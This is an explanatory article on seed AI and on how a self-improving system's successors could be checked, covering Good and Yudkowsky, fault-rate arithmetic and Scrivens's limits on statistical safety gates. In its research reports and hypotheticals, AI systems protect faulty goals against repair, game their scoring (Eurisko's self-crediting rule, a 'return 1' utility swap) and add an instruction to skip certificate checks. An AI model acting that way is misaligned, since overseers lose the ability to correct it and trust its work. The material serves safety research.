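# Seed AI and the verification of successors in a self-improving system

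## What a seed AI is and where the check on its successor comes in

A seed AI is a proposed artificial intelligence that would start with modest abilities and become far more capable by repeatedly understanding and rewriting its own design. Each rewrite produces a successor, which carries out the next rewrite. Proposals usually include a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each successor before it runs. The gate has to establish that the successor works correctly and that its goals are still good.

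### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines and declined to guess "what principles they will devise".

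Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, finds the argument in an earlier text that Good wrote in 1959. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how the process might work in practice. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to scale it up to that of a baby, and a little more to reach "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

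Good's 1965 paper famously calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The full paragraph, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, shows that the same sentence adds a proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso covers the first machine, which people build, but not the second, which the first machine designs, or any later ones. Relying on those successors requires some reason to think that docility passes from each machine to the next.

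A machine that out-designs every human can build better machines than humans can, but not necessarily better machines than itself. J. S. Hall made a similar point about human-level AI. If people can build a machine that equals them, that machine can build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either can keep improving without limit. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise, as Yampolskiy (2015) recounts in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. If a system AI₀ can produce a slightly more capable AI₁, and AI₁ can do the same for AI₂, then after n steps AIₙ is superintelligent. This induction holds only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system.

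### From tuning to redesign

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), claimed in the mailing-list post *Re: AI* to have invented the term "seed AI", which names the starting point of such a chain. He defined it as an AI that understands its source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to build nanotechnology.

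Two longer works expanded the definition. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a seed AI as having full access to its own source code at every stage, from an infant system that can only mutate bits of code blindly to a mature one that can change any byte of memory it can see. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that the AI's design must provide for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

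Self-understanding separates a seed AI from a program that merely tunes itself. Yudkowsky contrasts a seed AI with an optimizing compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and makes them run faster. A compiler may make many improvements, but it applies a fixed set of routines, leaves the program's design alone, and stops when the routines find nothing more to do. Running an optimizer on its own code does not help much. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is no gain. Genetic algorithms, which search for better program settings by trial and selection, also run into diminishing returns because they improve the parameters and seldom change the underlying method. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that also gets better at improving itself. Inventing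 a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not.

Yudkowsky made the same distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. His example of weak self-improvement is human culture. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, so it accumulates faster and faster, but human brains have stayed much the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains improve whatever is making the improvements. He argued that the growth of human knowledge doesn't guarantee that a seed AI would progress exponentially early on, when it has very little intelligence to apply to itself, or limit it to exponential progress later. He also denied that recursive self-improvement was an easy route to AI, since it needs a working intelligence to begin with.

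In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software of this kind. Schlak (2026) reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that by the summer of 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the AI company Anthropic and could speed up small parts of its own software, such as the code that controls how fast a model trains, but no AI could create a complete, improved copy of itself. People still chose which parts to improve and checked the results. The computer scientist Zitong Yang told Schlak that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems" was verification, the AI's ability to judge its own work.

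### One turn of the loop

Suppose a seed AI detects that it spends much of its time searching its own memory, so it writes a faster search routine. The new routine is the proposal, and the whole change counts as one rewrite, whatever its size.

Next the system predicts what the rewrite would do. The effect on speed is easy to predict, but the new routine might also return different memories, or the same ones in a different order, and so alter later decisions unrelated to searching. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explain why this step matters so much in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. In the same way, an AI should turn down a rewrite that would spoil its goals. But Gandhi refuses because he knows what the pill does, and an AI has the same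 protection only if it correctly predicts the results of its own modifications.

The gate then uses whatever evidence the earlier steps produced to accept or reject the proposed successor. If it accepts, the system installs the rewrite, the successor starts running and the loop begins again. The successor's faster memory will be used in both the next prediction and the next check.

The check comes before installation because a bad rewrite may damage the part of the AI that would have noticed the failure. When a tactic fails in the outside world, by contrast, the AI can revise its picture of the world and try something else. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a system that makes a million code changes in a row and has to avoid a catastrophe in all of them.

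At first, the programmers check each successor. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to work on small pieces of itself, against clear measures of performance that the programmers supply. He described the AI's contribution growing gradually. It begins as no more useful than an ordinary compiler, then improves a handful of components while the programmers do nearly everything else. Later it takes over a significant share of the work, though the programmers' creativity still drives progress, and eventually it makes the same kinds of improvement as they do, only less well. People can still check successors up to that point, but it is doubtful whether they can beyond it. *Creating Friendly AI* advised designers to plan for changes so rapid and self-directed that nobody could count on human input while they happened.

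Yudkowsky also thought that an external check would fail against a mature system: "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI." A system that can rewrite any of its code can remove any safeguard it sees no reason to keep, so the safeguard has to be one that the AI itself would judge desirable. He believed this was possible, since a young AI asked to assess another new and untested AI would recommend precautions, and an AI without the human bias in its own favour should reach the same verdict about itself. This argument applies only to an AI whose goals are already sound.

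According to Yudkowsky, the point at which very fast self-improvement becomes possible depends on computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting code, not on how far the programmers have got with its goals. The system could therefore be ready to take over the check on its successors well before anyone has reason to let it. Yudkowsky raised the possibility of asking the AI to wait while the programmers caught up.

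### Error-free and friendly

A gate checks a successor against a specification, a written statement of the requirements the successor must meet. A successor is error-free if it meets the specification in every case the specification covers. It is friendly, in Yudkowsky's sense, if its goals are beneficial to people and stay that way.

A hypothetical AI runs a hospital pharmacy under a one-line specification: fill every prescription you accept, correctly and within an hour. One possible successor aims for a clean record, so it accepts only the easy prescriptions. It is error-free under the specification, but some patients go without their medicine. Another shares the hospital's goal of getting every patient the right drug promptly, but its code confuses milligrams with micrograms for one rarely used drug. This successor is friendly but not error-free. A gate that checks successors only against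 the specification would pass the first and stop the second, though the second needs only a small repair.

Yudkowsky tells a story like the fussy pharmacy, but more extreme, that he recalled hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on it, something the request didn't rule out.

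In 2001 Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by its behaviour, as AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues defined it by motive, as AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". The later definition is more useful for checking a successor, since it specifies what every rewrite must preserve. Yudkowsky (2002), in the mailing-list post *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, even made friendliness part of the definition of seed AI. He described seed AI as general AI plus self-improving AI plus Friendly AI, and guessed that the three would take 80%, 10% and 10% of the effort. Most usage, including his own in 1999, treats friendliness as something that a seed AI may or may not have.

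A friendly system with a bug can usually recover, because it would try to find and fix the bug. Yudkowsky made an exception for errors in how an AI decides to change its own goals. A friendly version with such an error could accidentally install an unfriendly successor, which would not try to undo the change. He therefore wanted the AI to make these decisions only after looking very far ahead, and by deliberate reasoning rather than habit.

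### Proofs, tests and the ways a gate can fail

A gate can test a successor by running it on a sample of situations and watching what it does, or verify it by proving that it has some property. The difference matters even for tiny programs. A routine that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all, and a routine that failed on a single pair would almost certainly pass any test that anyone had time to run. A proof works from the text of the routine and the rules of arithmetic, and covers every pair. But it only shows that the routine meets the specification somebody wrote down, and does not correct errors in that specification.

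A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad successor and complete if it never rejects a good one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by rejecting everything, though the system then never improves, and completeness alone is easy to achieve by accepting everything. Getting close to both is difficult. The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, aims for soundness by installing only rewrites it has proved useful, so it rejects every good rewrite for which it finds no proof. A gate that relies on tests will normally accept some bad successors, so the important measure is its false acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts a bad successor.

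There are also limits to what can be proved about an AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue might have established that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones, but could not have established that it would beat Garry Kasparov. They hope for similar guarantees about what a self-rewriting AI is trying to do and how it changes itself. Such guarantees are at least conceivable because computer chips behave almost perfectly predictably, but the outside world is too unpredictable for a proof that the AI's plans will succeed.

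### Three ways to make a successor

In Yudkowsky's early descriptions, the AI edits its own code. This works well with a gate, at least when the edits are small, because the gate can compare the old code with the new and focus on what changed.

A system can also train a new model as its successor. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and in 1962 he compared training such a machine to training a baby, with demonstration and reinforcement. A trained network's behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical settings adjusted during training. The training program may be short and readable, but the finished model's goals aren't written in any line of it, so there is no obvious place to look for them when checking the successor.

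The system can also build a separate agent, which may run on other hardware while its builder keeps running. Good thought a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace it, and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. However, the distinction between improving itself and building a successor blurs over many generations. Yampolskiy expects recursive self-improvement to replace most of a system's source code from one version to the next, so it is hard to say what "self" refers to. He suggests treating the system as one that creates a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

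## Why each successor must be checked and how reliable the check must be

The case for checking every successor is that a seed AI goes through many rewrites, and each successor inherits its predecessor's goals, including any fault in them. A faulty version then decides whether to accept the next one, and if it is capable enough, it may resist repair.

### The argument for a check

Yudkowsky's figures for the number of rewrites range from the million code changes mentioned above to a billion. The larger figure comes from his 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both figures, which are not forecasts, apply to a system that improves mostly by small steps, whose effects are easier to predict than those of large ones.

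Checking successors differs from ordinary quality control because each successor can inherit faults from the system that designed it. If 1% of a factory's light bulbs are defective, the thousandth bulb is as likely to work as the first. But an AI designs its successor to pursue the goals it has at the time, so a fault in those goals that enters at the tenth rewrite is still there at the thousandth unless something removes it. Such a fault may also be hard to notice. A bug in a memory search slows the system down or returns wrong answers, but a system with a slightly wrong goal may score as well as before on every measure of ability.

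The gate can't be relied on to remove the fault, because the faulty version now operates it. As in the example of Gandhi and the pill, a system judges changes to its goals by the goals it already has. Suppose a rewrite leaves a hospital's AI trying to keep beds full instead of getting patients well. A later proposal to restore the original goal would empty some beds, so the AI would reject it even though the gate was working as designed.

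People outside the loop could still intervene. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in a summary on the website Self-Aware Systems (2007), predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions, the formal statements of their values, from modification. His prediction matters less for a young system. It may not understand that anyone could change its goals, and its programmers can restore yesterday's copy. The danger is that a fault enters early and nobody notices it until the system can defend it.

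### Why chip makers prove their designs

Even a system that protects its goals needs a check on each successor, since it may misjudge what a rewrite will do. Yudkowsky (2006) asked, "what if I try to modify myself, and make a mistake?" in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008.

Yudkowsky's model for avoiding such blunders was chip design. A software company can patch a bug, but a company that has sold a chip with 155 million transistors can't rewire it. Engineers therefore prove that the design is correct. A person chooses the intermediate steps, a complex program fills in the formal proof between them, and a much simpler program checks every line, which makes a proof of ten billion steps as reliable as a proof of ten. In 2006 neither people nor programs could do this alone, because people make too many mistakes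 to check so long a proof and programs had too many possible steps to search. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might be able both to invent large designs and to verify them, and that this was one way its goals could stay stable through many rewrites.

A chip designer, like the maker of a self-improving AI, has to find mistakes beforehand. But the designer has an exact specification for multiplication, and nobody has an equally exact one for good goals. The comparison supports the idea that people can make very complicated machinery extremely reliable, without showing that they can do the same for an AI's values.

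### The arithmetic of repeated rewrites

Suppose that each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a permanent fault, independently of the others. The probability that the system has no such fault after n rewrites is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after ten rewrites, 37% after 100, and 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

Designers can also start from the odds they want and work out how reliable each rewrite must be. For a 99% chance of no faults in 1,000 rewrites, the chance of a fault in each one must be no higher than about 1 in 100,000. For a million rewrites, the limit is about 1 in 100 million, and for Yudkowsky's billion, it is about 1 in 100 billion.

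These figures combine the chance that a proposed successor is bad with the chance that the gate accepts a bad one. The false acceptance rate measures only the second, so it can be somewhat higher. If one proposal in ten is bad, a gate that accepts 1 in 10,000 of the bad ones lets through about one fault per 100,000 proposals. Even that rate is hard to establish by experiment. To be 95% confident of it, an engineer would have to test the gate on about 30,000 bad successors, of the kinds it will meet in practice, and the gate would have to reject every one. For a million rewrites, the test would need 30 million bad successors.

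If a system needs only a few large rewrites, each check can be less reliable. With ten rewrites, a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 per rewrite gives a 99% chance that none has a fault. Each check can also take longer. A year of checking time allows about 30 seconds per rewrite for a million rewrites, but five weeks per rewrite for ten. However, a large rewrite has more places where a fault could be missed. Combining 100,000 small changes into one rewrite does not by itself reduce the total risk if each change is as risky as before. Training a new model from scratch is an extreme case, since it replaces nearly everything at once. Having fewer rewrites therefore helps if the extra time makes each check much better, or if the whole is easier to check than its parts.

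The calculation also treats every fault as permanent. Suppose instead that after each rewrite people have a 10% chance of finding and reversing any existing fault. In the long run, the line is then clean about 91% of the time. Repair can therefore make up for a mediocre gate, provided that the faulty versions do no lasting harm. But if one fault in twenty leaves the system able to block repairs, each rewrite has a 0.05% chance of introducing a fault that nobody can undo, and the chance of avoiding all such faults over 1,000 rewrites is about 61%. The gate therefore needs to be very strict about faults that block repairs, though it can be lenient about those people can reverse.

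### When faults are not independent

In practice, faults often share a cause. Suppose the check relies on one assumption that has a 1% chance of being false, and that every rewrite is good if the assumption is true and bad if it is false. Each rewrite, taken alone, still has a 1% chance of being bad. But the chance that all the rewrites are good is 99%, whether there are 100 or a billion, because they all depend on the same assumption.

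In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) argued for using something like mathematical proof mainly so that each rewrite would add no significant new risk of catastrophe. They didn't expect absolute safety, since the system would still carry its existing risks. If the axioms are true, the billionth theorem proved from them is as certain as the first. Testing adds risk with each rewrite because every new successor has another chance to pass by luck.

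Yudkowsky and Herreshoff limited the claim to certain kinds of rewrite at some stages of development. These rewrites could cause a catastrophic failure, for example by changing the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals. The system could use ordinary tests for other rewrites. But it would first have to sort the dangerous rewrites from the rest, and code that has nothing to do with goals can still alter decisions, as the memory search in the previous section showed.

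Dependence can also make the odds worse. One rewrite might weaken the gate slightly, making it easier for the next bad successor to get through, or each version might produce designs that are slightly harder to check than the last. Suppose the chance of a fault starts at 1 in 100,000 and grows by 1% of its current value with every rewrite. After 700 rewrites, the odds of a clean line are about 35%, compared with over 99% if the rate had stayed constant. But the gate might instead improve over successive rewrites. If the chance of a fault is 1% at the first rewrite and 1%/n² at the nth, the odds of a clean line never fall below 98%.

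The chance of at least one fault in a series of rewrites is no greater than the sum of the chances for each rewrite, whether or not the faults are independent. If each of a thousand rewrites has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault, the chance that all of them are fault-free is therefore at least 99%. It is hard to know whether the thousandth rewrite will meet that standard, because it will be proposed by a version of the system that nobody has yet seen.

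### Slow improvement spread over many parties

Hanson doubted that one system would go through so many rewrites by itself. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it never got far ahead of everyone else and soon lost most of its funding. Hanson argued that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He expected AI to advance in the same way, with groups that share standards and content beating loners who start from scratch.

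If Hanson is right, developers will have time to examine each version before the next arrives. He wrote in 2008 that developers who took the danger seriously would isolate their AIs, test their values, and slow down enough to keep track of progress. He saw overconfidence among some project leaders as the main risk. He thought that prediction markets, which combine many people's bets into a forecast, might correct that overconfidence better than designing a technical solution and advertising it.

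Yudkowsky replied that testing would not work because the context was "not i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Test results give a reliable error rate only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will later face. Tests on a weak AI under close supervision are not a fair sample of what a powerful one will do without supervision. Hanson asked why monitoring an AI up through near-human ability would reveal nothing useful about its later values.

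Unrepresentative tests would probably still expose some faults, and a developer who finds one can stop. But such tests can't provide good evidence for a fault rate like 1 in 100,000, because nobody knows how the rate changes when conditions change. Hanson's approach therefore depends on repair continuing to work or the number of dangerous rewrites staying small.

Hanson later estimated from past economic growth that the next great transition would take about a decade, and thought this gave standard testing practices plenty of time to reveal problems. The blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes the estimate and questions whether the historical trend justifies it. A different post with the same title, *contra hanson on ai risk*, objects that companies don't test most software nearly as well as Hanson assumed. It names chip design, medicine and aerospace as exceptions, but says software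 keeps failing even in those fields.

Spreading the work over many parties makes it more likely that at least one AI is free of faults, but less likely that all of them are. Suppose ten companies each take an AI through 100 rewrites, with an independent 1% chance of a fault each time. The odds that at least one company's AI is clean are about 99%, but the odds that all ten are clean are about 1 in 23,000. The first figure is the relevant one if the clean systems can keep the faulty ones under control, and the second is if one faulty system can do irreversible damage. The shared standards that Hanson expected would make the faults less independent, since a fault in a common component would affect every company that uses it.

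### A limit on statistical gates

Making a gate strict enough to have a very low false acceptance rate also makes it reject more good successors. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) calculated how large this loss is for gates that rely on statistical evidence, which measure some features of a proposed successor and accept or reject it based on the results. The calculation assumes that good and bad successors overlap, so that any measurement a good one can produce might also come from a bad one. "Good" here means only that the successor is safe, whether or not it is an improvement.

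For rewrite number n, δₙ is the gate's false acceptance rate. TPRₙ, the true positive rate, is the probability that it accepts a good proposal. Scrivens wants the gate to meet two conditions over an endless series of rewrites:

- The false acceptance rates δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … have a finite total.
- The true positive rates TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … have an infinite total.

If the total risk is finite, there is some chance that the gate never accepts a bad successor. Requiring an infinite total for good proposals rules out a gate that stays safe by eventually rejecting everything. The limit on risk is stricter than any real project needs. If δₙ were 1% divided by n, the total risk would be infinite, but the chance of accepting no bad successor would stay above 50% for roughly 10³⁰ rewrites, even if every proposal were bad.

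An inequality links the two rates at each step:

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙᵝ

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, and C is a constant that depends on how much good and bad successors overlap.

The proof uses the ratio of each measurement's probability among good successors to its probability among bad ones. The true positive rate equals the average of this ratio over the bad successors, with the ratio set to zero for those the gate rejects. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, bounds this average by the product of two factors. The first is based on the average of a power of the ratio over all the bad successors, which doesn't depend on the gate, and gives C. The second is the false acceptance rate raised to the power β. Lowering a gate's false acceptance rate therefore lowers the upper bound on its true positive rate.

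The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling falls. Suppose each successor gets a single score, and the scores of good and bad successors form two bell curves of equal width, with averages one standard deviation apart (Scrivens calls this a separation of 1). Then β can be 2/3 and C about 2.72. If δₙ falls in proportion to 1/n², its total is finite, so the gate meets the first condition. But the ceiling on TPRₙ then falls in proportion to 1/n^(4/3), which also has a finite total, so the gate fails the second.

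Scrivens proves that this happens whenever the false acceptance rate, δₙ, falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1. A second proof, by a different method, gives a bound that is 13% tighter in one example. The theorem doesn't cover slower rates such as 1/(n ln² n), whose total is only just finite. At that rate, the best statistical gate can in principle meet both conditions, so statistical gates don't strictly have to choose between accepting endless risk and ceasing to improve. The more useful result is a ceiling on how many good successors they can accept in a given number of rewrites.

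### A million rewrites

Suppose a system makes a million rewrites with a total risk budget of 1, meaning that the false acceptance rates may add up to 1. Suppose also that the separation is 1, meaning that the average good successor scores one standard deviation higher than the average bad one. The best plan is to spread the budget evenly, which allows a false acceptance rate of one in a million at each step. The gate's passing score must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average for bad successors, which is 3.75 above the average for good ones. About 87 good successors in a million score that high.

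Scrivens compares this with a sound gate that accepts half of the good proposals and no bad ones, for a total of 500,000. It is reasonable to assume that a sound gate rejects many good proposals, since *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete in general. The gap is much smaller for short series of rewrites:

| Rewrites | Allowed false acceptance rate | Most that a statistical gate can accept | Sound gate accepting half |
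|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 55 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

These totals assume a good proposal at every step. If only half the proposals are good, each gate accepts half as many. A risk budget of 1 also allows a lot of risk. If every proposal were bad, the chance of never accepting one would be 37%, the same as in the example with a 1% fault rate and 100 rewrites. Raising that chance to 99% requires cutting the budget to 0.01, and by the same formula the statistical gate could then accept only about two good successors in a million.

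However, the result depends heavily on the separation. A test with a separation of 1 is poor, and would classify only 69% of successors correctly if it were set to make both kinds of error equally often. A test with a separation of 4.75 would classify about 99% correctly, and under the original budget of 1 it could accept 500,000 good successors in a million, just like the sound gate. That assumes the bell curves remain accurate down to one case in a million, which would be hard to confirm. Still, the gap in the table comes as much from weak evidence as from the difference between testing and proof.

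Scrivens measured the separation in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). For random changes to neural networks that controlled three simulated robots, the separation was between 0.059 and 0.091, so the gates did little better than guessing. Scrivens also tested 18 statistical gates on changes to a robot's controller in a simpler simulation, where the robot had to steer around three obstacles. None of the gates met both conditions, and one that kept retraining on new data rejected everything after step 42. Two other gates accepted no bad changes when they could use the full simulator, because they were in effect running the complete safety check each time, which took much more computation.

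The theory has other limits, most of which Scrivens lists. It doesn't apply if the measurements separate good successors from bad ones perfectly, or if the designers restrict rewrites in advance to a known safe range. A statistical gate may be good enough for 100 rewrites or fewer with a generous risk budget. The theory also assumes that successors differ by continuous numerical changes, like those made in training a neural network. Edits to source code are discrete, so a seed AI that rewrites its own program, as originally conceived, may fall outside the theorem. The main results also assume that the statistical profile of good and bad proposals stays the same, which is doubtful when the designer making the proposals becomes ever more capable.

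### The ball verifier

Scrivens's example of a sound gate is a "ball verifier", which starts with a version known to be safe and accepts any successor close enough to it. In the obstacle simulation, 240 numbers determine how the robot moves. The starting version kept at least 0.326 units away from every obstacle on a fixed list of routes. Scrivens estimated that changing the 240 numbers by a total distance of 1 would shift the robot's path by at most 44.57 units. A change smaller than 0.326 ÷ 44.57, or about 0.0073, therefore can't push the robot into an obstacle on those routes. The gate only has to measure the size of the change, which takes about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a full simulation.

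The inequality applies to any rule that accepts some proposals and rejects others, whether or not the rule is called a verifier. This gate escapes the limit it sets because the ball contains no bad successors, so good and bad successors no longer overlap there. A gate therefore needs evidence that a bad successor could not produce. A proof can provide such evidence, but only for the successors it covers.

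When the random changes were as large as those in the tests of the statistical gates, fewer than one in a million fell inside the ball. Scrivens had to make them about 30 times smaller before the gate accepted all 500 proposals. The figure of 500,000 in the table likewise assumes changes small enough that half fall inside the ball. Many small safe changes may add up to less progress than a few large ones.

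The guarantee also assumes that the starting version is safe on the listed routes, that these routes are the ones that matter, and that the estimate of 44.57 is not too low. For networks of up to 17,408 numbers, Scrivens gives mathematical bounds that can replace the estimate. The published trials on language models rely on estimates.

One of these trials used GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Scrivens added 147,456 adjustable numbers to it, trained them for 30 steps, and counted a successor as safe if its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed below 32.6, twice the trained model's 16.3. The estimated constant was 0.168 after being multiplied by five for safety. Dividing the margin of 16.3 by this constant gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. All 50 random changes within the capped radius were safe, and 8 of 100 changes outside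 it were unsafe. If any of those eight lay closer than 97, the estimated constant was too low.

The trial is weak evidence of reliability. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and random changes may miss the rare directions in which a small change does great harm. GPT-2's skill at predicting text is also very different from the goals of a self-improving AI. Scrivens also derived a formula that gives a guaranteed constant for networks of this type. For a model the size of GPT-2, that constant allows only about 3.5 training steps before the successor leaves the ball. The companion paper calls finding usable bounds for large language models the key open problem.

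The system can go further than one ball allows by running a full safety check near the edge and drawing a new ball around the version that passes. Scrivens did this with a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. In four of five runs, the gate accepted no bad successors, but in the fifth it accepted six bad ones in 400 checks. In the run Scrivens shows in detail, the arm's safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls as the search for better performance moved the arm closer to the obstacles.

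Each new ball is only as trustworthy as the check at its centre. Scrivens trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps, using answers to ten adversarial prompts as the full check. The ball gate accepted 158 steps by itself, and the model passed all 42 full checks. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks, and the final version was unsafe by the 50-prompt check.

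## Stating what the successor must preserve

The hardest part of a gate's specification to write is the part about goals. "The successor must have the same goal" could mean that it keeps the same code, utility function or ranking of outcomes, that it behaves the same way on a set of test cases, or that it obeys the same prohibitions. Some of these are much easier to check than others, and each misses different faults.

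### What "the same goal" could mean

The simplest rule is to leave the code that contains the goal unchanged. A gate can check this almost instantly by comparing the old and new files. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat used this approach in Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s that invented rules of thumb and scored their worth. One of these rules quickly earned close to the maximum score of 999. Lenat's team found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Because Eurisko's rules could otherwise edit any safeguard, Lenat set aside a small section of code that the rest of the program could not change. Yudkowsky, who retells the story in *Creating Friendly AI*, thought that sealing off the goal code would probably work in the early stages of any AI but not in the long run.

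A successor can keep the same goal code and still pursue a different goal, because that code depends on the rest of the program. Suppose a hospital AI's goal is one line of code that counts the patients whom another module labels "well". A rewrite that loosens the criteria for that label changes what the AI pursues without changing the line. Requiring identical goal code also rules out harmless rewrites, such as one that makes the count run faster.

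A gate could instead require the same utility function, comparing what the code computes rather than how it is written. The faster count would then pass if it came with a proof that it always returns the same number. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would choose to keep its utility function. In their example, an AI is rewarded for winning at chess, which it plays through a text interface. A bug lets it replace its utility function with "return 1", which gives the highest possible value whatever happens in the game. They prove that an agent free to make any such change will decline if it foresees how the change would affect its later actions and judges that future by its current utility function. This is a formal version of the argument about Gandhi and the pill. The proof applies only to an agent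 that always finds its best action, which no real system does.

Requiring the successor to assign the same utilities is stricter than necessary, since doubling every utility changes no decision. Requiring only the same ranking of outcomes is too lenient. Suppose an AI recommends treatments by scoring death at 0, partial recovery at 0.5 and full recovery at 1, and its successor scores them at 0, 0.9 and 1. Both rank the outcomes the same way. An operation with an 80% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of death has an expected score of 0.8 in both versions, but only the original would recommend it over a certain partial recovery. A gate would therefore have to compare gambles as well as certain outcomes. It could not do so one pair at a time, because a million outcomes make about 500 billion pairs even without gambles.

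Comparing a successor's behaviour with its predecessor's on a set of test cases works for any system that runs, including a trained network whose goals appear nowhere in its code. But a successor that acts exactly like its predecessor has not improved, so someone has to decide which differences to allow. Behaviour also reveals little about the goal behind it. As Everitt and colleagues point out, any behaviour is the best possible under some utility function, such as one that gives the highest score to exactly that behaviour. Good results on the test cases are therefore compatible with many goals, which may lead to very different actions in other cases.

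The cases can also introduce a fault. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of rewriting. The experimenters, Roesner and Kohno, added benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which a careful program would reject. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

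A short list of prohibitions is easier for people to understand, and some prohibitions are precise enough that compliance can be proved. A gate might verify, for example, that a successor cannot transfer money without a signature. But the list doesn't limit anything it leaves out, and a system that never does anything satisfies it. Simple prohibitions can also be wrong. Yudkowsky asks whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has requested it with informed consent. A flat ban on killing would forbid the injection regardless of the patient's wishes.

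### Goals that refer to something outside the AI

In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed a different approach, in which the written goal is only the AI's current best guess at what it should do. He compared three ways an AI might represent its purpose.

An AI might try to achieve whatever its memory stores under the label "Friendliness", but it could then succeed by storing something easier there. If it instead tried to achieve a particular list of goals, changing what the label stores would no longer help, but the AI would reject any correction to the list, like the hospital AI in the previous section whose goal was to keep its beds full.

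Yudkowsky preferred a third way, which he called "external reference semantics". The AI treats its list as an approximate description of something outside itself, and treats the programmers' statements about friendliness as evidence about that thing. In his example, an AI is 90% sure that an action is friendly. It expects the programmers to approve 80% of friendly actions but only 1% of unfriendly ones, and to object to 90% of unfriendly actions but hardly any friendly ones. If they approve, its confidence rises to 99.86%. If they object, it becomes 99.9% sure that the action is unfriendly. If they say nothing, its confidence still rises to about 95%, because they are more likely to comment on an unfriendly action.

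An AI that is unsure whether its description of friendliness is right has a reason to let people correct it. If it is 90% sure that a plan fits the description, and 90% sure that the description is right, it should be 81% sure that the plan is friendly. Cutting itself off from the programmers would make it harder to find errors in the description.

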